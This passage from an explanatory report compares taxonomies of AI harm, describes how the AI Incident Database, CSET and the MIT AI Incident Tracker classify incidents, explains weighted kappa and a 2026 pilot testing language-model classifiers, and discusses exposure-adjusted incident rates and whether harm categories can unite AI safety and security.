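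The criticism is fair where Slattery and colleagues say that the Domain Taxonomy captures "consequent harms" and classifies risks by their effects. However, in the same paper they describe it as a catalogue of "hazards and harms", so they could answer that they never set out to list only harms. They also excluded documents that discussed the consequences of AI without identifying specific risks, and documents that discussed sources of risk only in very abstract terms, so their selection favoured the middle of the chain from source to consequence.

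The repository's purpose is a stronger reason to include sources of risk. Slattery and colleagues wanted a common frame of reference for people who use the same word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model does not leak its training data or that a government does not spy on its citizens. A shared vocabulary has to include the terms people use, and people call security vulnerabilities and governance failure AI risks. Removing every source would leave a list of harms alone, which would be less useful as a checklist. Gipiškis and colleagues themselves think it matters more that a list of risk sources is complete than how it is organised.

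The mixture makes it harder to assign a risk to a single category. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the repository's entries into the seven domains, and its labels matched the MIT team's 83% of the time. Many of the disagreements were not clear mistakes. For example, one entry described people using an ideal system for a purpose its creators did not intend. The language model filed it under misuse, while the MIT team had filed it under AI system safety.

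Separating harms from sources would still leave some overlap, because one event can hurt people in several ways. Another entry, for example, described AI-generated content that could spread false information, discriminate and leak private data. The MIT team put it under discrimination, and the language model put it under misinformation.

### Three lists that stay closer to harm

#### Harms to people and social groups

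Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks to find out how computing researchers describe harm. They define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from using a system in the world. A weakness that nobody has experienced therefore does not qualify. They group harms into five types, with 20 subtypes:

- **Representational harms** reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups. For example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women.
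- **Allocative harms** deprive people of opportunities or resources, such as a mortgage or welfare benefits.
- **Quality-of-service harms** occur when a system works worse for some groups. One study of speech recognition found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and people whom such systems misunderstand may have to change how they speak.
- **Interpersonal harms** damage relationships or a person's sense of control. They include stalking, loss of privacy and worse health.
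- **Societal harms** affect knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment.

Individuals, communities and social systems can suffer harm under this scheme, and Shelby and colleagues pay most attention to groups that society already excludes. This draws attention to some harms that a security team might not think of as damage. For example, having to repeat a sentence five times to a voice assistant is a small loss that affects some people more than others.

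The scheme is less useful for comparing severity, because a single subtype, diminished health and well-being, covers car crashes, emotional distress and reputational damage. It also covers few harms to businesses. A company that loses money to a fraudster has no obvious place, because the economic losses in the scheme mostly concern inequality between groups. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on academic work with a Eurocentric outlook, and that any fixed list can discourage people from imagining other harms.

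#### Harms from reported incidents

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on events instead of academic articles. Its source is more than 1,500 incidents and issues in a public collection called AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). More than 25 volunteers helped write the taxonomy, and they revised it after testing drafts on 39 of the incidents.

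The result has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms:

| Type | Specific harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Identity theft; loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Injury; death; damage to property |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction; harassment; trauma |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation; loss of trust |
| Financial and business | 7 | Lost earnings; loss of confidential information |
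| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination; wrongful arrest; loss of privacy |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Job losses; damage to public health |
| Political and economic | 7 | Election interference; damage to critical infrastructure |
| Environmental | 8 | Pollution; loss of biodiversity |

These categories are much finer than those of Shelby and colleagues, which put death and distress in the same entry. They also cover a wider range of victims, including individuals, groups, organisations, societies and the environment, and the entry for deteriorating health mentions animals. The general definition is narrower than the list because it limits harm to "third-parties". That seems to exclude the company running the system, but the list includes damage to a business's own operations.

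Abercrombie and colleagues leave out causes and risks so that the taxonomy does not depend on a particular technology, but some entries still fail the test. Over-reliance is an excessive belief in a system's accuracy, and a person can hold that belief for years before the system makes a serious mistake. Concentration of power may lead to inequality and instability, according to its definition, but it can exist before either occurs. High energy consumption is a source of harm for the same reason as in MIT's subdomain.

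Users of the taxonomy also mark each harm as actual or potential. A harm is actual if the reports on an incident explicitly state that it happened, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. This label helps separate a harm from its cause, because a user can record over-reliance as actual and a resulting injury as only potential. The label depends on what journalists and other authors chose to report, so a harm that nobody wrote about will be missing.

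The taxonomy leaves out what caused each harm. It records "bodily injury" the same way whether a robot malfunctioned or an attacker took control of it. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest adding causes in a later version, but warn that this would require more interpretation.

#### Harms with victims and attributes

Khan and Prithula designed their taxonomy for adversarial AI. They argue that the usual security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability are too narrow to describe what people can lose. Six of their eleven categories cover harm to individuals, such as physical, psychological and financial harm. The other five cover harm to the world around them, including ecosystems, infrastructure, companies and political life.

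They classify victims separately, in seven classes:

- individual people, living or dead
- groups and communities
- institutions and organisations
- animals, plants and other life
- natural systems
- buildings, software, services and other things people have made
- abstract and social constructs, such as democratic norms or trust

The broadest view of who or what can suffer harm includes things such as data centres, and this changes the result of the test. If a data centre can be a victim, a cyberattack that shuts it down has already caused harm, even if every customer has a backup and notices nothing. The same shutdown is still a risk source if only people count as victims. Two analysts could therefore apply the test correctly to the same event and disagree because they count different victims.

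Khan and Prithula also describe each category by how reversible the harm is and how long it lasts, both of which affect its severity. They rank environmental harm as the least reversible category (nobody can bring back an extinct species) and financial or occupational harm as the most reversible (a bank can refund stolen money).

A whole category is too broad for such a ranking. Physical harm, for example, includes both bruises, which heal, and deaths, which are permanent. The ranking even puts damage to infrastructure above physical harm to people, partly because a collapsing bridge can kill someone. The information on duration is even less reliable because several notes appear beside the wrong category, such as a note about rebuilding infrastructure beside physical harm. An analyst would do better to judge reversibility and duration for each event.

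Khan and Prithula's list of harms also includes "exposure to cyberattack", which is a source of harm by almost any standard, because a system can be exposed without anyone attacking it. They intended the categories to be mutually exclusive and report that the list covers all the harms in the AIAAIC collection. They also tested it on harms from 16 works of science fiction. Broad coverage does not show that every entry is a harm or that each harm fits only one category.

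### A loss of trust that nobody can prove

Suppose someone uses AI to fake a recording in which a city's election office announces that voting has moved to another day. The office corrects the story within an hour, and everyone who wants to vote does so. A survey later finds that the recording has made residents less willing to believe the office, though none can show that they have lost anything.

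If only individuals count as victims, the lower trust is a risk source, because nobody is worse off yet. Harm might follow the next year if some residents ignore a genuine notice about a closed polling station and miss their chance to vote. If the office or society counts as a victim, the harm has already happened.

All five schemes have somewhere to put the case:

| Taxonomy | Likely category | What suffers the harm |
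|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Disinformation at scale, or pollution of the information ecosystem | The taxonomy has no separate list of victims |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Societal harms | Part of society |
| Shelby and colleagues | Information harms, or political and civic harms | A social system |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Loss of institutional trust, or loss of confidence and trust | A public institution, or the office's reputation |
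| Khan and Prithula | One of several entries on trust | The office, or trust itself |

Shelby and colleagues allow for this kind of case, noting that people often feel societal harms only indirectly and that such harms need not come from a single incident. That is sensible, but it fits poorly with their definition of harm as a lived experience, since no particular resident needs to have experienced the harm.

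Abercrombie and colleagues list loss of trust under two types of harm, reputational and political. The reputational entry requires a "misleading or unfair" change in how people see someone, while the political entry, which covers the erosion of trust in public institutions, does not require the change to be unfair. The change is unfair here because the office did nothing wrong. If the office's own chatbot had given out the wrong date, residents would have good reason to trust the office less, and their caution might protect them from the next mistake.

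Khan and Prithula go furthest by treating "relational trust and legitimacy" as a possible victim in its own right. Damage to trust then counts as a harm, but it becomes easy to count the same harm several times. Their list has entries involving trust in four categories: corporate, social and political, reputational, and relational. An analyst could use one survey to record damage to the office's reputation, to public trust and to democratic norms.

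The labels "actual" and "potential", from Abercrombie and colleagues, allow a more careful record of the case. The survey supports labelling the loss of trust in the office as actual. The missed votes should be labelled potential until someone finds a resident who did not vote as a result.

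## Classifying incidents by harm, and how consistently it is done

Counts of incidents by type of harm mean little unless different people tend to give the same event the same label. Even two careful people may disagree about whether a fake recording has harmed anyone. Several teams have classified events in the AI Incident Database (AIID), so it is a good place to check how often labels agree.

### The AI Incident Database

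The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of reported AI incidents, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. As Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, it was modelled on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each publicly known software weakness a single identifier so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. The AIID does the same for harmful events involving AI, in the hope of making similar ones less likely.

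Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds evidence about an existing one. According to the database's guide, they should look for a specific event and ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The word "alleged" means editors don't have to prove what happened. The definition also includes near harm, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, so it is broader than those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, which require actual harm. If a danger has not yet led to any known event, the AIID records it separately as an "issue".

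Even with a definition, it can be hard to say where one incident ends and another begins. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a risk model. Many fell into debt, and some lost their children to foster care. The AIID records this as one incident, although an editor could argue for one per family. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty model came into use or can say when the harm to the families ended.

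Popular products raise a similar problem. If a translation service makes the same offensive mistake for thousands of users, recording every case would soon fill a database with near-copies. The AIID's editors have proposed calling these "variants", meaning incidents that have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. The number of entries therefore does not measure how many people were harmed or how many harmful events occurred.

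### What CSET counts as AI harm

The most detailed attempt to label AIID incidents by harm came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out its AI Harm Framework. An event counts as AI harm only if it has all four of these elements:

1. an entity, such as a person, a company or a place
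2. a harm that the entity experienced or could have experienced
3. a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of an AI system
4. an AI system

The third element excludes some accidents that involve AI. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes after a maintenance check. The train's AI did not contribute to the crash, so CSET does not count this as AI harm. CSET does count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model was slow to recognise someone crossing outside a crosswalk. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had behaved differently or been absent.

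The fourth element depends on the definition of AI. For its work on the AIID, CSET counted machine learning and similar techniques as AI, but not fixed formulas. One formula for estimating kidney function included an adjustment for race that made Black patients seem healthier than they were, and it probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. CSET does not count this as AI harm, although the damage was serious and the AIID has an entry for it.

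Excluding incidents that don't meet a definition of harm lowers the totals. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* count both all the incidents CSET annotated and those that met its definition of AI harm. Of the 43 annotated incidents involving unequal treatment by race, 37 met the definition. Of the 28 in transport and storage, 21 did.

#### Tangible and intangible harm

CSET divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income, is material, so an outsider can observe it and check afterwards that it happened. Intangible harm, such as psychological distress or a violation of privacy, usually cannot be observed directly, even when its effects can.

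Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm because people agree more often about tangible harm. The annotators were most consistent about deaths. They disagreed more about cases such as a Scottish football club's automatic camera, which kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed much of the match. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say it distressed the fans or the referee.

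The framework also separates harm that definitely occurred, a "harm event", from harm that could reasonably have occurred, a "harm issue". A near miss is an issue in which harm was imminent. Suppose a self-driving car fails to see a red light:

- If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event.
- If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, it is a near miss.
- If the junction is empty, it is an issue but not a near miss, because the same fault could hurt someone another day.

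CSET applied this distinction only to tangible harm. For intangible harm, the annotators found the distinction too unclear and the news reports not detailed enough. Its taxonomy for the AIID therefore records three kinds of intangible harm without indicating whether they occurred: harmful content, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, and damage to rights or democratic norms. A count of discrimination cases in this data may include some in which nobody was harmed.

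Two annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the labels, and CSET checked a random selection before publishing them. This process catches mistakes, but the published label does not show whether the annotators initially agreed. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but could not remove them, partly because people bring their own cultures and experiences to the work.

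Some uncertainty comes from the incident reports. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page covers about 100 incidents that CSET labelled with an earlier edition of its taxonomy. Annotators recorded that harm had occurred in 41 cases and had nearly occurred in 15, but they could not tell whether it had in the other 44.

CSET stopped annotating incidents in June 2024. Its project notes (CSET, 2023, later updated) give a total of nearly 300 incidents over two years. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels among the more than 750 in the AIID. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used "more than 200" of these labeled incidents to study how harm comes about. Hoffmann notes that CSET did not choose the incidents at random, so their proportions do not represent those in the AIID or in the world.

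### One incident, by harm and by technical cause

The AIID also hosts a taxonomy of technical causes called Goals, Methods and Failures (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*). For each incident, an annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault led to the harm.

News reports nearly always mention the AI system's goal, sometimes its technology and seldom its faults, so annotators label them in that order. After identifying the goal, they look up earlier incidents with the same goal to see which technologies those systems used, and then which faults such technologies tend to have. They attach the relevant passage from a report to each label, explain their reasoning, and mark the label "known" or "potential".

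In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". The annotators gave each incident an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 technologies and 3.8 causes of failure. The average for causes is highest partly because outsiders can often think of several plausible faults and cannot rule any out. By September 2024, 188 incidents had these labels.

Incident 72 shows how the two taxonomies differ. In October 2017, a Palestinian man posted a photograph of himself with a bulldozer on Facebook, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours on suspicion of planning an attack with the bulldozer. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

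Pittaras and McGregor use this incident as an example and label its goal "Translation". The other labels in the table come from applying the published definitions.

| Taxonomy | What it records | Label for incident 72 |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Who experienced harm | The man whom the police arrested |
| CSET | Kind of harm | Intangible: damage to civil liberties |
| CSET | Link to AI | Police acted on the false translation |
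| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal | Translation (known) |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Technology | A neural network for translation (potential) |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Technical fault | Too little comparable Arabic in the training data (potential) |

The label "intangible" is odd here, because an arrest is as easy to verify as a broken arm, and Hoffmann and Frase themselves say that rights violations are relatively easy to assess. If the man also lost a day's pay, CSET's annotators would record a tangible harm as well, but only if a journalist had mentioned the lost pay.

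Facebook confirmed that its system had made an error, but this does not identify the kind of error. The second taxonomy is more useful for preventing a repeat, even though two of its three labels are guesses. Pittaras and McGregor record only technical causes, so it leaves out the fact that nobody who could read Arabic checked the post, which the police could have fixed at once.

For the same reason, their taxonomy does not suit incidents in which the technology worked as intended. When a fraudster uses a convincing deepfake, a fake video or recording made with AI, the technology has not failed. CSET's taxonomy can record the victim's lost money whether or not anything malfunctioned.

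### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Reading reports takes people a long time, and no taxonomy hosted by the AIID covers the whole database, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The MIT AI Incident Tracker instead uses a language model to classify the reports. The company Arcola AI built and runs the software. The tracker now classifies 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

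The model reads the reports on an incident and labels the incident with MIT's Causal Taxonomy and Domain Taxonomy. It also assigns one of the EU AI Act's risk levels, which range from minimal to unacceptable, and rates the severity of the harm.

The severity scale has 13 categories of harm, and the model rates each at one of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page, ten of the categories draw on CSET's work and include physical harm, property damage and financial loss. The team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

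Rating each type of harm separately has an advantage over using a single label, because the analyst does not have to choose between types. A fake video, for example, could rate as serious for psychological harm and negligible for physical harm. But the same incident can then appear in several categories, so the category totals do not add up to the number of incidents. "Negligible" is also ambiguous, because it covers both trivial harm and harm that no report mentions.

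The scale rates individual incidents, so it misses diffuse harms that build up over many events. Such harms may be large in total without producing a single event that a journalist would report. The Initiative gives the example of workers losing jobs to AI. Hoffmann adds the effects of AI companions on human relationships and of overreliance on AI in education.

#### What its labels show

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview*, about half of the reported incidents are labelled "intentional" and only 2% are labelled "pre-deployment". In MIT's database of risks, 35% of the classified risks are intentional and 13% are pre-deployment. The timing figures differ partly because the public usually finds out about a developer's mistake only once people are using the system, even if the mistake happened before deployment.

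CSET's annotators reached a very different result on intent for their first 100 incidents, calling 72 accidental and only four "deliberate or expected". The two groups of incidents come from different periods, and deepfake video is now the most common purpose of the systems in the tracker. The definitions also differ. CSET asked whether the system had behaved roughly as the people responsible for it expected, while MIT asks whether the risk was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The different results therefore do not mean that AI users have become more malicious.

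Incident 72 also shows how much a single domain label can leave out. The causal labels are fairly clear, since an AI system made an unintentional error after deployment. But the tracker can assign only one subdomain, and "false or misleading information", "lack of capability or robustness" and "unequal performance across groups" would all be reasonable.

### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

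The simplest way to compare two people's labels is to count how often they match. This works for categories with no natural order, such as MIT's domains. On a severity scale, though, it treats a disagreement between "minor" and "moderate" the same as one between "negligible" and "catastrophic". Two people can also match by chance, especially if both use the same label most of the time.

Quadratic weighted kappa deals with both problems. It gives each disagreement a penalty equal to the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a gap of one level costs 1 and a gap of two levels costs 4. It then compares the total penalty with the total expected if the same ratings had been paired at random:

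weighted kappa = 1 − (actual penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. A negative score means worse than chance.

Suppose Ann and Ben each rate ten incidents as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). Each gives five 1s, three 2s and two 3s. The table compares two ways their ratings might line up.

| Ann's rating | Ben's rating | Penalty for each | Incidents in case A | Incidents in case B | Incidents expected by chance |
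|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Total penalty** | | | **4** | **8** | **12.2** |

The last column comes from multiplying the two people's totals. Ann gives a 1 to half the incidents and Ben gives a 2 to three in ten, so chance alone would produce that pair in 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5 incidents.

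In case A, Ann and Ben match on six incidents and are one level apart on the other four, so weighted kappa is 1 − 4 ÷ 12.2, or about 0.67. In case B, they match on eight incidents but are at opposite ends of the scale on the other two. Kappa is lower, at about 0.34, because those two disagreements are much larger.

Kappa can also be low when people agree on most incidents. Suppose Ann and Ben rate ten incidents. They both rate eight of them as 1, and each rates a different one of the other two as 2. They match on eight out of ten, but the actual penalty is 2 and the penalty expected by chance is 1.8, so kappa is about −0.11. Since nearly every rating is a 1, chance would also produce many matches, so kappa depends heavily on whether they agree about the few incidents rated 2.

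### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of whether language models classify incidents as consistently as experts do. The team chose ten AIID incidents, one from each of MIT's seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports independently and applied the tracker's instructions without outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each rating.

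Eight language models classified the same incidents. They were Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time, and seven possible replacements: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, GPT 5.2, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The team compared each model's labels with the reviewers' final labels. Each model had to agree with the final labels at least as closely as the two reviewers had agreed with each other before their discussion.

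The reviewers' agreement on harm severity was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.56 for the EU AI Act risk level. On a common scale for interpreting kappa, these values are "fair" and "moderate". The Initiative suggests several reasons, including incomplete reports, differences in the reviewers' experience and taxonomies that call for judgement. Many of the severity ratings were probably at the lowest level, since most incidents do not cause most kinds of harm. In that case, the reviewers may have given the same rating more often than a reader would expect from a kappa of 0.31, while disagreeing about the harms that did occur, which matter most to someone looking for serious incidents.

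With the original instructions, the models did well on everything except the EU AI Act:

| Taxonomy | Number of ratings | How the models compared with the human standard |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several met or beat it, most clearly Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Much worse; four of the eight models scored below zero |
| Cause | 30 | All eight beat it comfortably |
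| Domain | 10 | Most were close to it; only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above |
| Subdomain | 10 | Those that fell short did so by about one incident |

The four models with negative scores were Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. Models had trouble telling the law's risk levels apart, but their errors did not lean strongly in one direction. Across all the models and instructions tested, 43% of the errors put the risk too high and 57% too low.

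To improve the results, the team had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their EU AI Act ratings and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification separately, then all five together. With the combined instructions, Opus 4.6 met or beat the human standard on all five taxonomies.

The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents to test its consistency. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. In a tracker, consistency keeps an incident's label from changing when the incident hasn't, but a consistent model can still make the same mistake every time.

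#### How far the results go

With only ten incidents, one different answer on the domain taxonomy changes a model's score by ten percentage points. If a model matched the reviewers on seven of the ten, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. The Initiative therefore treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. The 100 severity ratings come from the same ten incidents, so they are less informative than 100 independent ratings would be. A misleading report could affect all ten ratings for one incident.

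The human standard also favours the models. Suppose the final labels are correct and each reviewer first got two of the ten incidents wrong, but on different incidents. The reviewers would have agreed on only six, which would be the human standard. A model that got three wrong would match the final labels on seven and beat that standard, despite making more mistakes than either reviewer. The pilot therefore does not show that any model is as accurate as an expert.

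The improved EU AI Act result warrants even more caution, because the team wrote the new instructions after seeing errors on these ten incidents and then tested the instructions on the same ten. Some of the gain may not carry over to other incidents. The Initiative plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check this. The pilot also covered only ten categories of harm, so it provides no evidence about the three the team has added.

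Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, ran a similar check with narrower questions. A language model and several people decided whether AIID incidents matched a precise description, such as an injury involving a self-driving vehicle. They measured agreement with ordinary kappa, which corrects for chance but treats all disagreements alike. The average kappa between people was 0.56 for self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for harmful chatbot conversations. The average between the model and people was higher, at 0.69 and 0.81 respectively.

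The model did worse on one part of the task, judging whether a self-driving vehicle incident involved the relevant kind of harm. People agreed with each other at 0.80 on this, but the model agreed with them at only 0.51. Mengesha and colleagues used three or four human raters per question, ran one model once, and describe the exercise as a sanity check.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says on the tracker's main page that it has not yet completed a systematic validation study. Its harm taxonomy page says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other, and mentions a forthcoming article. The pilot supports that comparison for only a handful of incidents.

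Until there is a larger study, a change in the tracker's percentages may come from the classifier rather than from the incidents. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page put 35% of incidents in the EU AI Act's high-risk tier and 3% in the unacceptable tier. The later figures are 26% and 5%. New incidents could explain the change, but so could a different model or different instructions, and the models did worst on this taxonomy.

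### Why incident counts are not rates

Even perfect labels would not show how dangerous AI systems are. The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm gets reported:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose that use of a chatbot triples while the harm per conversation halves, so total harm rises by half. If journalists also double the share of cases they report, the number of reported incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2). A reader who saw only the count might conclude that the chatbot had become three times as dangerous, even though the risk per conversation had halved.

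#### What gets reported

Most reporting to the AIID is voluntary, and a fairly small group does much of it. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had made 4,932. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across, although some also run searches.

A harm enters the database only if someone notices it, realises that AI was involved, records it and tells a person who will publish it. A contributor must then find the report, and an editor must accept it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a US chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. The chatbot's answer will probably be recorded as an incident, but many people could be refused loans because of the credit-scoring model without anyone noticing the pattern.

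Language also skews the AI Incident Database (AIID), where more than 99% of reports were in English in March 2023, according to Hoffmann and Frase. Hoffmann later added that media coverage favours harms that grab attention or fit a current debate. An increase in recorded deepfake incidents may therefore partly reflect an increase in articles about deepfakes.

Different collection methods can produce very different numbers. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to group news articles about the same event, but only if they appear within about four days of each other. In 2026 it had 9,218 incidents, while the AIID had 1,460. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matches for 2025. Three were left after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

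Entries in the AIID can have the opposite problem, because a single entry can cover thousands of harms. The same search found 12 matching incidents in the AIID for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms between them. Nearly all of these harms came from two entries, one about OpenAI's figures on users with suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

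#### Allowing for exposure

Epidemiologists face a similar problem. They can learn little about how dangerous a disease is from the number of people who fall ill unless they also know how many were exposed to it. Mengesha and colleagues apply this idea to AI by estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods. Exposure means opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held.

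Self-driving cars are their clearest case because US companies must report certain crashes to the national road safety regulator:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 times as many |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3 times as many |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | Down by about 42% |

Crashes nearly doubled, but the cars drove more than three times as far. The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate based on Waymo's share of all self-driving miles. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two figures for that share, 49% and 68%. The lower figure alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the higher about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so we can be more confident that the rate fell than by how much.

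Their case on chatbots and self-harm is weaker. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they estimate 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses. Total harm would then have risen, even though the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%.

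That fall depends almost entirely on one company's data. OpenAI published how often different versions of ChatGPT gave undesirable answers in difficult conversations about self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues applied those rates to all such conversations, on every company's chatbots. They also assumed that the same percentage of users had these conversations in both years, so their estimate of exposure rises only because the number of users does. They acknowledge that this approach could hide differences between products, and that teenagers, who feature in most well-known suicide cases, often use character-based chatbots, for which there is less information.

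Mengesha and colleagues classify each case by combining its trends in harm per use and exposure. "Escalating" means that harm per use is rising and exposure is not falling. "Mitigating" means that exposure is growing while harm per use is not. They classify both self-driving cars and chatbots as mitigating, with a probability of 91% for the cars and 59% for the chatbots. The label can sound too reassuring, since the total number of people harmed may still be growing.

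Rates are hardest to calculate for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not disclose how many attacks they attempt and victims seldom report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms led to data breaches. In the best data they found, recorded breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attributed the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations had supplied data. No source recorded how many of the attacks had used AI, and the researchers classified the trend as unknown.

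## The case that harm categories unite safety and security

An attack on an AI system can cause the same kind of harm as an accident. Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers patients' questions about their medical records. A programming error makes it show one patient's HIV diagnosis to a neighbour, and later a thief tricks it into revealing another patient's diagnosis. A safety team would normally investigate the error and a security team the theft, but a harm-based taxonomy puts both under loss of privacy.

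The argument for using harm categories to bring the two fields together goes like this:

1. People suffer the same loss whether an accident or an attack causes it.
2. An organisation with limited money and staff has to compare losses and decide which to deal with first, so it needs one scale for all of them.
3. Accidents and attacks have harm in common, so harm is the natural unit for that scale.

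The argument works well for damage that has already happened, less well for predicting attacks, and least well for security failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

### Two papers on combining safety and security

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that anyone managing AI risks should explicitly cover both fields, however they define them. For example, researchers might call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include attacks, while officials who read the term narrowly might leave attacks out. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration already had risk management rules for medical device manufacturers, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched a 2023 technical report on a language model and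 found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none in a discussion of AI security.

One way to distinguish safety from security is by what each protects. Safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from attackers. The two overlap when an attacker compromises a system and the system then hurts people, since a security failure has led to a harm that concerns safety. This supports the use of harm categories, because a record of harms covers such cases.

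However, Qi and colleagues warn against blurring the two fields. An organisation that thinks mainly about determined attackers may neglect cheap measures that would prevent many accidents but that an attacker could get around, while one that thinks mainly about accidents may overlook how much damage a capable attacker could do. They recommend setting separate goals for safety and security and checking both, which does not require a common scale of harm.

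Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent, but they also want the two fields to work together. They propose that developers consider both from the start of the design process, test for both accidental failures and attacks, and put safety engineers and security experts on the same teams. They insist that strength in one field can't make up for weakness in the other.

Safety and security sometimes need each other's methods. For example, an emergency shutdown is a safety measure, but it needs protection from attackers who might disable it. Their methods can also conflict. Lin and colleagues point out that making a model easier to inspect helps its developers find faults but may also expose its weaknesses to attackers.

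Both papers therefore support cooperation between safety and security, but neither proposes harm as the common unit. Lin and colleagues come closest when they write that both fields aim to reduce harm. However, they conclude that the fields should stay distinct because accidents and attacks need different tools.

### The same loss from an accident and an attack

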